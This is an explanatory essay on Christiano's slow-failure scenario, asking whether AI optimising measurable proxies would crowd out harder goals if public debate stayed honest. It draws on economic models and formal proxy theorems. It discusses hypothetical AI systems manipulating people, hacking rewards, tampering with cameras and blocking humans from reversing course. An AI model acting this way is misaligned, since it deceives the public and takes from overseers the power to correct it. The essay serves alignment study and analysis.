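# If public debate stayed honest, would AI that optimises measurable goals still crowd out the rest?

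## What does the slow-failure story claim, and what is left of it without manipulation?

The slow-failure story describes how people could gradually lose control of their future to artificial intelligence (AI), without a machine revolt. It comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a short post on the web forum LessWrong. Christiano works on AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that try to do what people want.

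In Part II of Christiano's post, some AI systems come to seek influence for themselves, and the story ends in a sudden breakdown. The AI systems in Part I have no such aim, but they are good at reaching goals that people can measure, such as more profit, higher reported satisfaction or less recorded crime. People hand them more and more of society's work, and the measurable goals gradually replace what people originally wanted. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He meant to describe what happens if people fail to solve alignment, but he told a commenter that his median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

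Much of the damage in the story comes from manipulation, which leads consumers, investors and voters to believe whatever improves the metrics. Without it, people could still inform each other and argue honestly. They might then see the problem and stop it, or measurable goals might crowd out everything else anyway. Christiano doesn't settle which, because he treats manipulation and the pursuit of measurable goals as one story.

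### The story step by step

Christiano starts with the example of someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. That person can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work, or can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to search for actions that will win his vote. Both techniques suit any goal whose success can be measured within a short time. But if the person instead wants to help Bob find out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, success can't be measured quickly. The results may take years to appear, and even then it takes judgement to say what the vote contributed. Data still help, but only someone who understands why an action should turn out well can interpret them.

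A goal is easy to measure if someone can score success soon and with little effort, which makes it possible to try many strategies and keep the best. It is hard to measure if success shows late, unclearly, or only to someone who understands the case. Christiano gives five pairs of such goals.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
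| Reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Improving reported life satisfaction | Helping someone live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing effective control over resources |

Each entry on the left can serve as a proxy for its neighbour on the right, meaning a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of the goal it is meant to track. A proxy works well while the two move together. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. The rows differ in how this happens. Persuasion diverges from the search for truth mainly through manipulation, but reported crimes can fall because reporting has become a nuisance, and wealth on paper can consist of assets that the owner cannot sell or direct, without anyone lying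 in either case.

Goals that are easy to measure have always been easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning, in which software improves at a task by adjusting to data, to widen the gap because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search enormous ranges of possible actions. In a comment on the post, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make matters worse when human organisations already chase what they can measure. Christiano replied that machine learning largely consists of techniques for trying many things and doing more of what works. He granted that advanced AI need not be biased towards measurable goals, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

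In the next step, human reasoning loses relative influence, even if it does not get worse. Today people can steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want, and nothing else that plans competes with them. As automated search finds a growing share of the strategies in use, the same amount of human thought has less influence. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined ten billion people alongside a hundred billion AI systems of roughly human ability. His best guess was that if those systems pursued goals at odds with what people want, the larger group would get its way.

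As the proxies stop tracking their goals, people cope for a while by improving them and adding restrictions against the abuses they have seen. In Christiano's account, this phase ends when the repairs become too complex for human reasoning and need trial and error of their own. For example, a city might judge its police by recorded crime. Officers begin to leave minor reports unfiled. When someone notices, the city adds a yearly survey of victims, and everyone involved understands why the survey helps. Many rounds later, the city has automated patrols, automated audits of the patrols and automated checks on the audits, and no official can explain why one arrangement should work better than another. The city can still compare arrangements by their results, for instance by counting scandals. But that count is another proxy, so the city ends up looking for whatever keeps it low.

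In the end, the many systems that pursue simple goals resist large-scale repairs. There may never be a point when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Some of the public vaguely senses a problem but backs reforms that don't address it, and well-informed people are in real doubt. Christiano closes by saying that human reasoning has lost to "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception", improved by trial and error.

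The failure may not be as slow as the label suggests. Christiano told Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, that Part I covers the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome, and that this period might look pretty brief to an onlooker. He called his own line about humanity spreading through the stars the most misleading sentence in it. He guessed to Filan that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour obsolete. If that guess is right, a public debate that needs ten years to find a problem and act on it would come too late, even if everyone in it were honest.

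### Which of the four examples need manipulation

Christiano describes the late stage through four examples, which concern investors, legislation, law enforcement and corporations. They can be sorted by whether they involve manipulation, which here means changing what people believe or want by bypassing or misleading their judgement, including by deception.

The investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to affect the world. Eventually they live among advisers "who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact." Without manipulation this example fails, because the false belief keeps the investors from seeing that their money does nothing. A similar failure could still happen without anyone lying. Christiano described to Filan a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that somehow nothing happens. This person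 never learns whom to talk to, what is happening on the ground, or whom to hold accountable. But this investor knows that the money is achieving nothing, and can complain or, if there is an alternative, move the money.

In the story, lawmakers also optimise laws to seem to address real problems. They eventually succeed by undermining people's ability to perceive problems and by offering ever more convincing stories about where the world is heading. All of that is manipulation. Without it, a legislature would still favour measures with quick, visible results, because even correctly informed voters cannot yet see the results of slower ones. That is a far milder fault, and democracies already live with it.

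Police forces in the story aim to reduce complaints and raise citizens' reported sense of security. They do this by creating a false sense of security, hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Nearly all of these methods distort what people know or restrict what they can say. Coercion is a partial exception, since a curfew or constant searches can reduce recorded crime while everybody knows what the police are doing. But citizens who are free to discuss a curfew may also vote against it. They will also complain about it, which works against the police's aim of reducing complaints unless the police silence them too.

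The corporate example holds up best without manipulation. Christiano writes that companies will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, and that eventually this will mostly mean manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Only the first of these is manipulation by definition. Extortion works because the victim understands the threat. Theft often relies on concealment, but it can also rely on victims being too weak or too scattered to recover their property. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, may happen through withheld data and slanted briefings, but it may equally happen through lawful donations, well-paid jobs for former officials and better lawyers, all on the public record. Without deception, the example requires weak enforcement. Theft that everyone knows about does not stay profitable for long in a country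 with working courts, so the example would also have to assume that the courts and regulators have themselves declined or come to serve proxies of their own.

Although these examples alone make manipulation look almost essential to the story, most of Christiano's reasons for doubting that anyone would repair the damage don't involve manipulation.

### What does not depend on it

A proxy can fail without the AI telling anyone anything, true or false. In a comment on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson imagined a learning system that controls a city's traffic lights and has the task of minimising jams. It makes drivers go round in circles, because a moving car does not count as part of a jam. The drivers will notice, so the argument depends mainly on what would stop people from fixing the problem.

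One obstacle is competition between states. Christiano expects a country that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily. Appearances matter here too, since he adds that seeming prosperous is one of the goals the whole system optimises for. But a rival's stronger army is real, and honest debate would only make citizens more aware of it. Individuals and firms face a similar problem. When Filan asked why people could not take the work back from AI systems, Christiano answered that they may have nothing comparably efficient to hand it to, and that opting out might be a very hard coordination problem.

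Complexity does not need deception either, and the clearest example comes from Christiano's exchange with Shulman. If developers train systems to do whatever will predictably lead to videos that people rate as acceptable, Christiano thought the systems could really avoid killing people, and the videos would still look fine once things had gone badly wrong. To see the problem, viewers would have to understand facts that are beyond human comprehension. Shulman objected that this kind of training also rewards tampering with the camera, a danger Christiano had himself written about. Christiano answered that most routes to tampering pass through intermediate stages with hints that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, so the safeguard would fail only quite late. If he is right about the order, there is a period when people watch genuine footage without understanding what it shows, and a rule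 against lying would not prevent that failure.

Opposition from other optimisers comes in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a company whose profit depends on some practice openly fights a reform with lobbyists, lawsuits and threats to move abroad. In the strong form, which Christiano describes in the interview with Filan, a collective of AI systems much more powerful than humanity could, he says, clearly stop people from reversing course. Honest debate would not help against that. The strong form is also hard to tell apart from the influence-seeking of Part II. A commenter called Mau quotes a later remark in which Christiano treats the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and calls such power-seeking the main way the problem becomes locked in.

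Lock-in means a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse, even if they want to. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, pointed out that AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in Part I, so the scenario is an existential catastrophe only if some worse world becomes permanent. Clarke found the original post unclear about how likely lock-in was and how bad the locked-in world would be, and went on to propose several mechanisms that might cause lock-in. If physical power alone causes it, the quality of public debate matters only beforehand, while people can still act on what they learn.

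During that period, it would be unclear whether things were going well. Christiano expects people to be getting richer for a while, and Clarke reads him as saying that they would be better off in absolute terms than today. If so, their loss would consist of gaining less than they could have. That is much harder to notice than an absolute loss, because people can compare the present with the past but can't observe how well off they could have been.

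Even a small, familiar case can divide informed people. Clarke gave predictive policing in the United States as an example of a harmful proxy, saying that the algorithms are biased against people of colour and that police departments keep them because they help to meet crime targets on a limited budget. Rohin Shah, summarising the post for the Alignment Newsletter, was not convinced. He asked whether, with the power to choose and time to reflect, we would really prefer higher crime, higher costs and only human bias to lower crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. Clarke called this a good point, and added that choosing the algorithm in one case might entrench its use in others. Neither was misleading the other, but they lacked figures that would have helped, and no figure could put the goods they were weighing on one scale.

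### What uncorrupted discourse means

Uncorrupted discourse is the assumption that people exchange information and arguments without manipulation or suppression, though with limited time, attention and knowledge. Suppression includes censorship, threats against people who speak, and hiding records that others are trying to find. The assumption covers only communication, so AI systems may still run factories, set prices and direct patrols by optimising proxy measures as hard as people allow.

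A definition of manipulation should not require intent to mislead, although everyday ideas of lying and much of the law on fraud do. In the slow-failure story, a search process may keep a misleading message simply because it works, so a definition that required intent would count the worst cases as honest. A more useful test is whether a message would keep its effect if the audience knew how and why the sender had selected it. For example, a forged photograph would lose its effect, whereas a sound argument would usually keep it.

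The assumption that public debate stays honest is weaker than it may sound. Some facts would still be unknown. If no engineer understands why an automated factory runs as it does, honest engineers will say so, and the public will learn only that the engineers don't know. Attention would still be scarce, so a true and important report may go unread because it is four hundred pages long and appeared in a busy week. People who have read the same report may still rank safety, privacy and cost differently, and each side may be right about the facts. Finally, a public that has reached the correct conclusion may have no means of acting on it.

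The line is easier to state than to apply. A commenter on Christiano's later essay *decoupling deliberation from competition* complains that almost nobody works on defining which behaviours count as manipulation. The essay is about keeping people's reflection on what they want separate from their competition with each other. Four cases show where the difficulty lies.

Every speaker chooses which facts to mention, and that choice can manipulate people even when every fact is true. A defence lawyer who argues one side deceives no one, because the court knows the lawyer's role and also hears the prosecution. But a police chief who announces that burglaries have fallen, and leaves out that assaults have risen, manipulates listeners by inviting them to conclude that the city is safer. The difference is harder to detect when an automated system generates a thousand true statements and sends each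 reader the one most likely to sway them. The exchange is honest if the statement sways readers because it bears on their decision, but not if it bypasses their judgement by playing on a private fear. A reader who sees only that one statement may be unable to tell which has happened.

The assumption that public debate stays honest allows any advertisement that gives the price and describes the product correctly, whatever it cost. It also allows a thousand such advertisements for every notice a charity can afford. So even in an honest debate, whoever profits most from a measurable goal can buy the most attention for it. Advertising that pairs a drink with pictures of happy friends gives no reasons at all, and a strict reader would exclude it because it bypasses judgement. But that reading also excludes a good deal of ordinary commerce, so the assumption would then describe a world some distance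 from any that has existed.

In another of his examples, Hobson imagines a system told to reduce crime rates, which makes the crime report form longer. Fewer victims file a report, and the recorded rate drops. Hobson expected people to realise quickly what the system was doing, and to have to patch it many times before it found a method they would not notice. No one has lied. A victim who decides that a stolen bicycle is not worth an hour of paperwork has used her judgement well. Any corruption comes afterwards, if the city publishes the new figure as a fall in crime without mentioning the form, because readers then draw a false conclusion. If it publishes both, the debate stays honest even though the measure has become worse. And if the form grows so long that hardly anybody can finish it, the city has suppressed complaints, just as if it had forbidden them. The case therefore passes from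 acceptable to unacceptable by small steps, none of which contains a false statement.

Suppose a game becomes so good that people stop discussing politics, though they believe nothing false and nobody prevents them from speaking. If they would, on reflection, endorse how they spend their evenings, then public debate can go quiet without being corrupted. But if the makers tuned the game by trial and error until players kept going long after they wanted to stop, it changes behaviour by bypassing judgement and counts as manipulation. The commenter niplav, reviewing the post, considered present-day attention-grabbing systems a variant of Part I and described many acquaintances as somewhat addicted to the internet, but admitted to having only a medium-strength intuition and no research. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a related case, value capture, in which people or institutions adopt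 a simplified metric in place of their own richer values. For example, a runner might start out wanting health and end up wanting a higher number on her watch, but it would be a stretch to say that the watch manipulated her.

How much of the story is left depends partly on how broadly we define manipulation. If we count every influence short of explicit argument, we remove most of the story by definition and are left with an assumption that hardly any society could meet. If we count only false statements, most of the story remains, including many things that most people would regard as trickery. A definition between these counts an influence as manipulation if it would stop working once the audience knew how it worked. This rules out the police chief's announcement and the game that players cannot put down, but allows the lawyer, the loud but accurate advertiser and the form whose effects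 the city openly reports.

### Two questions and three answers

If public debate stays honest, we still need to ask whether easy-to-measure goals would crowd out the hard ones, and whether correction would follow. Crowding out is the loss of effort, resources or attention for one goal because people or machines pursue another one harder. As the traffic-light example shows, it can begin without any communication. Correction requires people to detect a harm, trace its cause, agree on a remedy and carry it out, in that order. Honest debate most directly affects the early steps. Competition and opposition mainly affect the last one, while complexity gets in the way from the beginning.

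Manipulation may be essential to the failure, because without it people would notice proxies diverging from what they are meant to measure while they could still fix them, much as Hobson expects them to notice the longer form. The sorting of the four examples supports this view. Alternatively, manipulation may only speed the failure up, because competition, complexity and ambiguity would cause the same failure more slowly. The genuine footage that nobody understands supports this second view.

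The assumption that public debate stays honest may also be impossible to meet. Christiano's opening example of an easy-to-measure goal is persuading Bob, and a society that gets better at reaching such goals also gets better at persuasion. Wei Dai, another commenter, had separately listed the danger that AI-powered "memetic warfare", a contest of engineered ideas, might make all humans effectively insane. Christiano considered this a different problem, not related as such to whether AI systems try to do what people want. Dai replied that it looked to him like an extreme case of getting what one can measure. Both have a point. People could use perfectly obedient AI systems to manipulate one another, but it would also be odd if optimisation for measurable results excluded changing people's minds.

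This last answer is compatible with either of the other two. If manipulation is essential to the failure and nobody can keep it out, Christiano's story stands largely as he told it. If it is essential and people can keep it out, protecting public debate would nearly solve the whole problem. If manipulation only speeds up the failure, protecting debate delays it, and how much the delay helps depends on whether goals that are hard to measure still get crowded out when everyone is telling the truth.

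## How can a proxy crowd out other goals when nobody is deceived?

Economists were studying versions of this problem in which nobody is deceived long before Christiano wrote his post. They call it a principal–agent problem. A principal, such as an employer or a government, hires an agent with different interests to do work, but can reward only what somebody can check. In several of the best-known models, both sides understand the arrangement, and the agent still shifts effort away from whatever nobody can check.

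### Effort moves to the task that pays

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the narrow skills on the test. The argument doesn't depend on cheating, though a footnote mentions a teacher in South Carolina who passed the answers to her class. It assumes only that a teacher has limited attention and that the test measures only some of her work.

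In the model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, as when both use up the same working day, and complements if it makes the other easier. When tasks are substitutes, a bonus for one gets more work out of the agent on that task but also draws work away from the other. If the principal can't measure the other task, they can use money to encourage it only by lowering the bonus for the measured task.

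Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure when the job ends, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. A job done without any care is worth nothing, however early it ends. Suppose also that the contractor will work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides them between care and speed. The homeowner can then ask for the best mix, and the contractor will provide it. But if there is even a tiny bonus for speed, every hour he moves from care to speed earns him a little more for the same work, so he moves them all. The best contract therefore contains no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do.

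The result reverses if the tasks help each other. The numerator of the paper's formula for the best bonus is B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder each task becomes as the agent does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the agent does more of it. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus for test scores goes up. If the tasks compete strongly enough, the best bonus is below zero, which means the principal gains by penalising measured success.

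Crowding out can be avoided in this model, because one person sets the bonus and knows what it will do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another, so that a strong bonus for the measurable tasks can't draw effort away from the rest. But somebody still has to decide how many workers to assign to each kind of task, and if that decision follows measured results, the measurable tasks will draw workers away from the rest instead.

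### Quality that no contract can specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) showed that quality can suffer even when the client sees what is happening. Its main case is a private prison. The government's contract fixes a price and a basic service, but nobody can list in advance every way a manager might save money, for instance by hiring fewer or cheaper guards. Both sides see each cut and the harm it does, but neither can prove it to a court, and the contract is vague enough that the cut does not breach it.

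A private contractor can cut costs without asking anyone, and he keeps going until another dollar's worth of effort saves him only a dollar. For society, he should stop earlier, when the saving minus the value of the lost quality equals a dollar. Suppose that at a private prison, one more dollar's worth of effort would save $1.20 but lower quality by 90 cents' worth. The contractor gains 20 cents, so he goes ahead, but society has spent a dollar to gain 30 cents. The government can see the damage and describe it correctly but can't stop it under the contract.

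This does not mean that governments should run everything themselves. A public employee needs approval for any change and receives at most half of what it gains, so he puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving the service. In the model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. Private provision is better when cost cuts do little harm. Public provision is better when the harm nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them as contractors do. Hart and colleagues leave out cuts that do more damage than they save, which favours the contractor.

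Hart and colleagues also describe a case in which the distortion disappears. If customers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, a supplier who cuts quality has to accept a lower price. Hart and colleagues consider it plausible that customers can judge schools, but probably wrong to assume that they can judge health care. Accurate information therefore protects quality when it reaches people who can understand it and switch suppliers. Prisoners may understand it, but they can't move to another prison.

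Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare a machine's reward function, the formula that scores its results, to a contract with gaps, and regard the gaps as fundamental rather than the result of poor engineering. Human employees fill many such gaps because they are reluctant to do things that people around them consider wrong. A machine does this only if its designers find a way to build it in. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applied Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI systems that exploit flaws in their reward.

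### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, make the argument without contracts or wages, using only a human, a robot and a limited supply of resources. They describe the world by L attributes. The human's utility U, a number for how good a state is, rises with every attribute. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible, so once resources run out, more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot receives a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes and raises that proxy as far as it can.

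Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, true value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with five of each, whereas a system that puts everything into two of them ends with about 14.

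A simple theorem explains this. If the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower a missing attribute a little further, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and so improve its score. The robot lowers community well-being only to free resources that raise its score elsewhere.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable and the gains elsewhere large. Their main theorem therefore adds two conditions, which apply to any chosen level of value, u. The first is that the states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u form a compact set, one that is bounded and includes its edges. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The second is that at least one missing attribute can fall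 low enough. If both hold, pursuing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually brings value down to u or below. The level u can be as low as one likes, though a lower u may require an attribute that can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that no such general guarantee exists without compactness. The main way to meet that condition is diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it takes.

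The theorem applies to a proxy that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human look at the world at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. If the robot may behave in the worst possible way, for instance by destroying a great deal of well-being for a little revenue, the human should switch it off at once. So they assume an efficient robot, which takes from the attributes outside the proxy only what it needs to raise the proxy. The human can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. Near the current state, any rise in this proxy is a real improvement. The human chooses a new proxy as the state changes. If a proxy can include at most k attributes, this works until the k + 1 most important attributes all matter equally. If the robot can also hold everything outside the proxy constant,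 a proxy made of the most and least valuable attributes at each step leads to the best feasible state.

This is demanding for the human, who must see the whole state of the world, including the attributes the proxy omits, and know which attributes matter most at that moment. The robot must not change the world faster than the human can react, or interfere with the human's power to correct it. Whether a public could fill the human's role depends on how well open debate works.

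### When maximising a proxy does harm and when it does not

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this solution is circular. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about. If they could measure every attribute and knew how much each one mattered, they would hardly need proxies. This is partly right, but measuring something occasionally is different from measuring it all the time. A school inspector can spend a week in a school and form a fair view of how well the pupils think, but nobody can repeat that week after each of a million trial lessons. Periodic inspections could correct an easy measure that the school uses every day, though they would not help with goals whose results take twenty years to appear.

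Neth accepts that the attributes missing from a proxy fall to their minimum, but thinks compactness is the wrong test of whether this does harm. He imagines a world with two good things, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can go below zero. Value is x + y, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Optimising happiness as the proxy leaves about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began with three units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with two of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one. It also rules out any measure of value that has a limit on how bad things can get, although maximising a proxy can do harm under such a measure too.

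He replaces it with two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state contains more than the minimum of some missing attribute. Maximising the proxy then never leads to the best outcome. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

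These conditions correspond to forgone gain and absolute loss. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the best feasible value minus the value that the proxy finally produces, and the actual proxy loss as today's value minus that same final value. In his example, the best state has about 3.32 units of each good and a value of 6.64, and the ideal loss is about 2.4 wherever the world begins. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world begins with three units of each good. If it begins with two units of each, the actual loss is negative, so people gain.

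Sometimes a proxy does no harm. If value is x + 2y and the only limit is that x + y may not exceed 5, then a unit of y is always worth two units of x but takes the same resources as one, so maximising y alone also maximises value. The proxy is harmless here because the two goods are perfect substitutes and it measures the more valuable one.

Neth supports Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded, and that there may be reasons for arrangements we can't fully measure. This seems reasonable for many goals, but someone could reject it for a particular one. For example, a hospital might spend so much time on ceremonial meetings that everyone would gain if they stopped, even though nobody can measure what the meetings contribute. The results also describe only the long run, so we can't tell from them how soon the harm begins without further assumptions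 about how optimisation proceeds.

### A worked example

Suppose a society divides its resources between a measured good m, such as income, and an unmeasured good h, such as time with friends. Resources grow steadily from 10 to 20, but the pursuit of m drives h down evenly from 5 to 0. The table shows the value of this path under two formulas. Under √m + √h, each good contributes separately, with diminishing returns. Under √(m·h), each good is worth more when there is more of the other. The table also shows the value of an even split, which would be best under both formulas.

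| Stage | Resources | m | h | √m + √h | with an even split | √(m·h) | with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| One third | 13.3 | 10 | 3.3 | 4.99 | 5.16 | 5.77 | 6.67 |
| Two thirds | 16.7 | 15 | 1.7 | 5.16 | 5.77 | 5.00 | 8.33 |
| End | 20 | 20 | 0 | 4.47 | 6.32 | 0 | 10.00 |

The society gains three units of m for each unit of h it gives up. Under √m + √h, value rises from 4.47 to a peak of 5.16, by which time h has lost two-thirds of its starting amount. At the peak, a unit of h is worth exactly three units of m. After that it is worth more than three, so each further exchange lowers value, which ends back at 4.47. People are never worse off than at the start, but they end up no better off despite having twice the resources. An even split of the final 20 units would have given them a value of 6.32.

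Under √(m·h), value peaks earlier, a third of the way along, and is back at its starting level by two-thirds. At the end it is zero, and it would still be zero if resources had grown to a thousand, just as the homeowner's job was worth nothing without any care, however fast it was done. Under √m + √h, enough growth can make up for any loss of h. If resources reached 40, value would be 6.32 with no h left, which is higher than at the start. If the two goods were perfect substitutes, so that value was simply m + h, value would double from 10 to 20 and the loss of h would be no reason for complaint.

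Neth's conditions distinguish these cases. Under √m + √h, Minimal Balance holds because the best split always includes some h. Actual Balance narrowly fails when resources reach 20, because a society without any h is then exactly as well off as it was at the start. It would have held at 19. Growth can therefore turn an absolute loss into a missed gain without restoring any of the lost h. Under √(m·h), Actual Balance holds however rich the society becomes.

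Two people could therefore agree on every figure for m and h and still disagree about whether things had gone badly. Someone who thinks a high enough income can make up for having no friends will see a missed opportunity at worst, while someone who thinks a life without friends is empty at any income will see a catastrophe. Real goods probably differ in how replaceable they are. A private garden can replace much of what a public park provides, but it's hard to see how any amount of material comfort could replace courts that people trust. Much of the dispute over the slow-failure story is about how many goods are as hard to replace as trusted courts.

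The forgone gain also depends on where the growth came from. The figure of 6.32 assumes that resources would have doubled anyway. If the pursuit of m caused all the growth, an even split would have left the society with 10 units and a value of 4.47, no better than what it got. But if only half the growth had survived an even split, the value would still have been 5.48, more than the society reached at its peak. Anyone who defends a measurable goal because it creates wealth has to claim that most of the growth depends on neglecting everything else.

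### Proxies that help at first

Most proxies help people at first, which can make these models look too pessimistic. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post about formal models of Goodhart's law, acknowledges this objection. If a measure consists of the true goal plus unrelated random error, choosing the highest score still tends to choose a good outcome. Under a wide range of assumptions, more optimisation keeps helping on average, so harm requires more specific conditions than random error in the measure.

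The post illustrates this with the old story of a Soviet nail factory that officials judged by the number of nails it made. That number is a good guide to how many machines to buy, because in this simplified factory extra machines change only the quantity. It is a poor guide to the shape of the mould, since a smaller mould gives more nails but also smaller ones. Even so, if the mould was far too big, a smaller one at first improves both the number and the size. Once the factory has made every improvement that makes nothing else worse, a position economists call Pareto optimal, it can make more nails only by making them worse in some respect. According to the post, most real organisations are probably near that position already, because nobody objects to a change without drawbacks. Increasing the number further may still help if the factory was putting too much weight on quality, but eventually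 the loss of quality outweighs the gain.

Goodhart's law covers several faults, and random error is among the mildest. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes four, none of which depends on a lie. A measure may be only loosely related to the goal, and the relation weakens among high scorers. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the best few among very tall players are probably not the tallest. A measure may also accompany success without causing it. If a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for questions, the class will ask questions that get in the way of learning. People may choose a measure because it is simple, as when dieters counted all fat together although different fats have different effects. The goal itself may also be confused, as when committee members with incompatible aims settle on a number that serves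 none of those aims.

Crowding out can happen without any of these faults. In the worked example, the figure for m is accurate throughout, so a better measure of m would change nothing. People lose h because h and m draw on the same resources and only m has a target.

If the harm comes from optimising a proxy too hard, optimising it less should prevent it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a result of this kind for AI systems. They note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. A robot that acts at random just falls over, but a vastly capable robot with a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world to suit it. Under their assumptions, pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe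 once a system is capable enough, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. With the right limit on its capability, the same system produces valuable results.

A proxy that is only slightly wrong can cause a severe loss when it is optimised strongly. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also attaches a small reward to a stage that is only a means to that goal. An agent that maximises its average score on this proxy stays at that stage and never reaches the goal, much as someone might save for retirement and never retire.

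Neth's own remedy, which he calls chill optimisation, is to pursue the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better one. This requires much less knowledge than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method, because people only need to tell whether life as a whole is improving. He admits that even this is hard when effects are delayed or when something else may have caused the change. In the worked example, under √m + √h, the rule would stop the society at the peak of 5.16 and prevent the decline that follows. It would give no warning before that, because value is still rising while two-thirds of h disappears. The signal to stop is also very faint, because value changes little near the peak. Between one third and two thirds of the way, h halves and value rises by less than four per cent. Just past the peak, h falls by another 40 per cent, from 1.67 to 1, and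 value drops by less than one per cent.

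## Does AI make measurable goals easier to reach than the rest?

In the worked example, income crowded out time with friends only because income had a target, which could happen without computers. Christiano adds that machine learning will widen the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals. If AI helped with both equally, his story would describe an old problem that AI barely changes.

### Why training favours cheap scores

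In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. With a million dollars to spend on scoring, a developer can score a billion attempts if a program checks each answer for a tenth of a cent, but only ten thousand if a specialist has to read each one for $100. If the goal is to give children a good education, the first clear results take about fifteen years to arrive, whatever the budget. Many of the recent gains in AI reasoning have come from rewarding results that a program can verify, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

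Christiano's claim is about relative ease, so it could be true even if AI helped with every goal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a critique written about two years after the story appeared, thought this made the claim less alarming. He pointed out that Google's search engine gives people much better access to information than they had before, even though Google mainly optimises it for things it can measure. He also said he would have made the same objection a few centuries ago to a warning that human muscle would lose out to machines. Christiano replied that he saw no way for physical power to favour some long-term goals over others. A lorry, for example, carries bricks for a school as easily as for a prison. But automated reasoning might suit some goals much better than others, and then the future would move towards those goals even as everyone got richer.

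Christiano expected selection among organisations to add to the effect, because those that pursue measurable goals would do better and come to control more resources, even if competition were no fiercer than today. Ngo doubted this. He argued that a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth, and that chasing a metric helps an organisation only if its success depends on people who watch the metric. Christiano answered that long-run earnings and survival are measurable too, and that firms do well because these goals are close to short-run measures.

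This answer stretches the idea of an easy goal. Whether a firm survives for twenty years is clear, but nobody can run a thousand trials of it, as the firm can with this week's sales. If weekly sales are a good guide to survival, Christiano is right about firms. If they aren't, the firms that follow them most closely should fail more often, as Ngo says.

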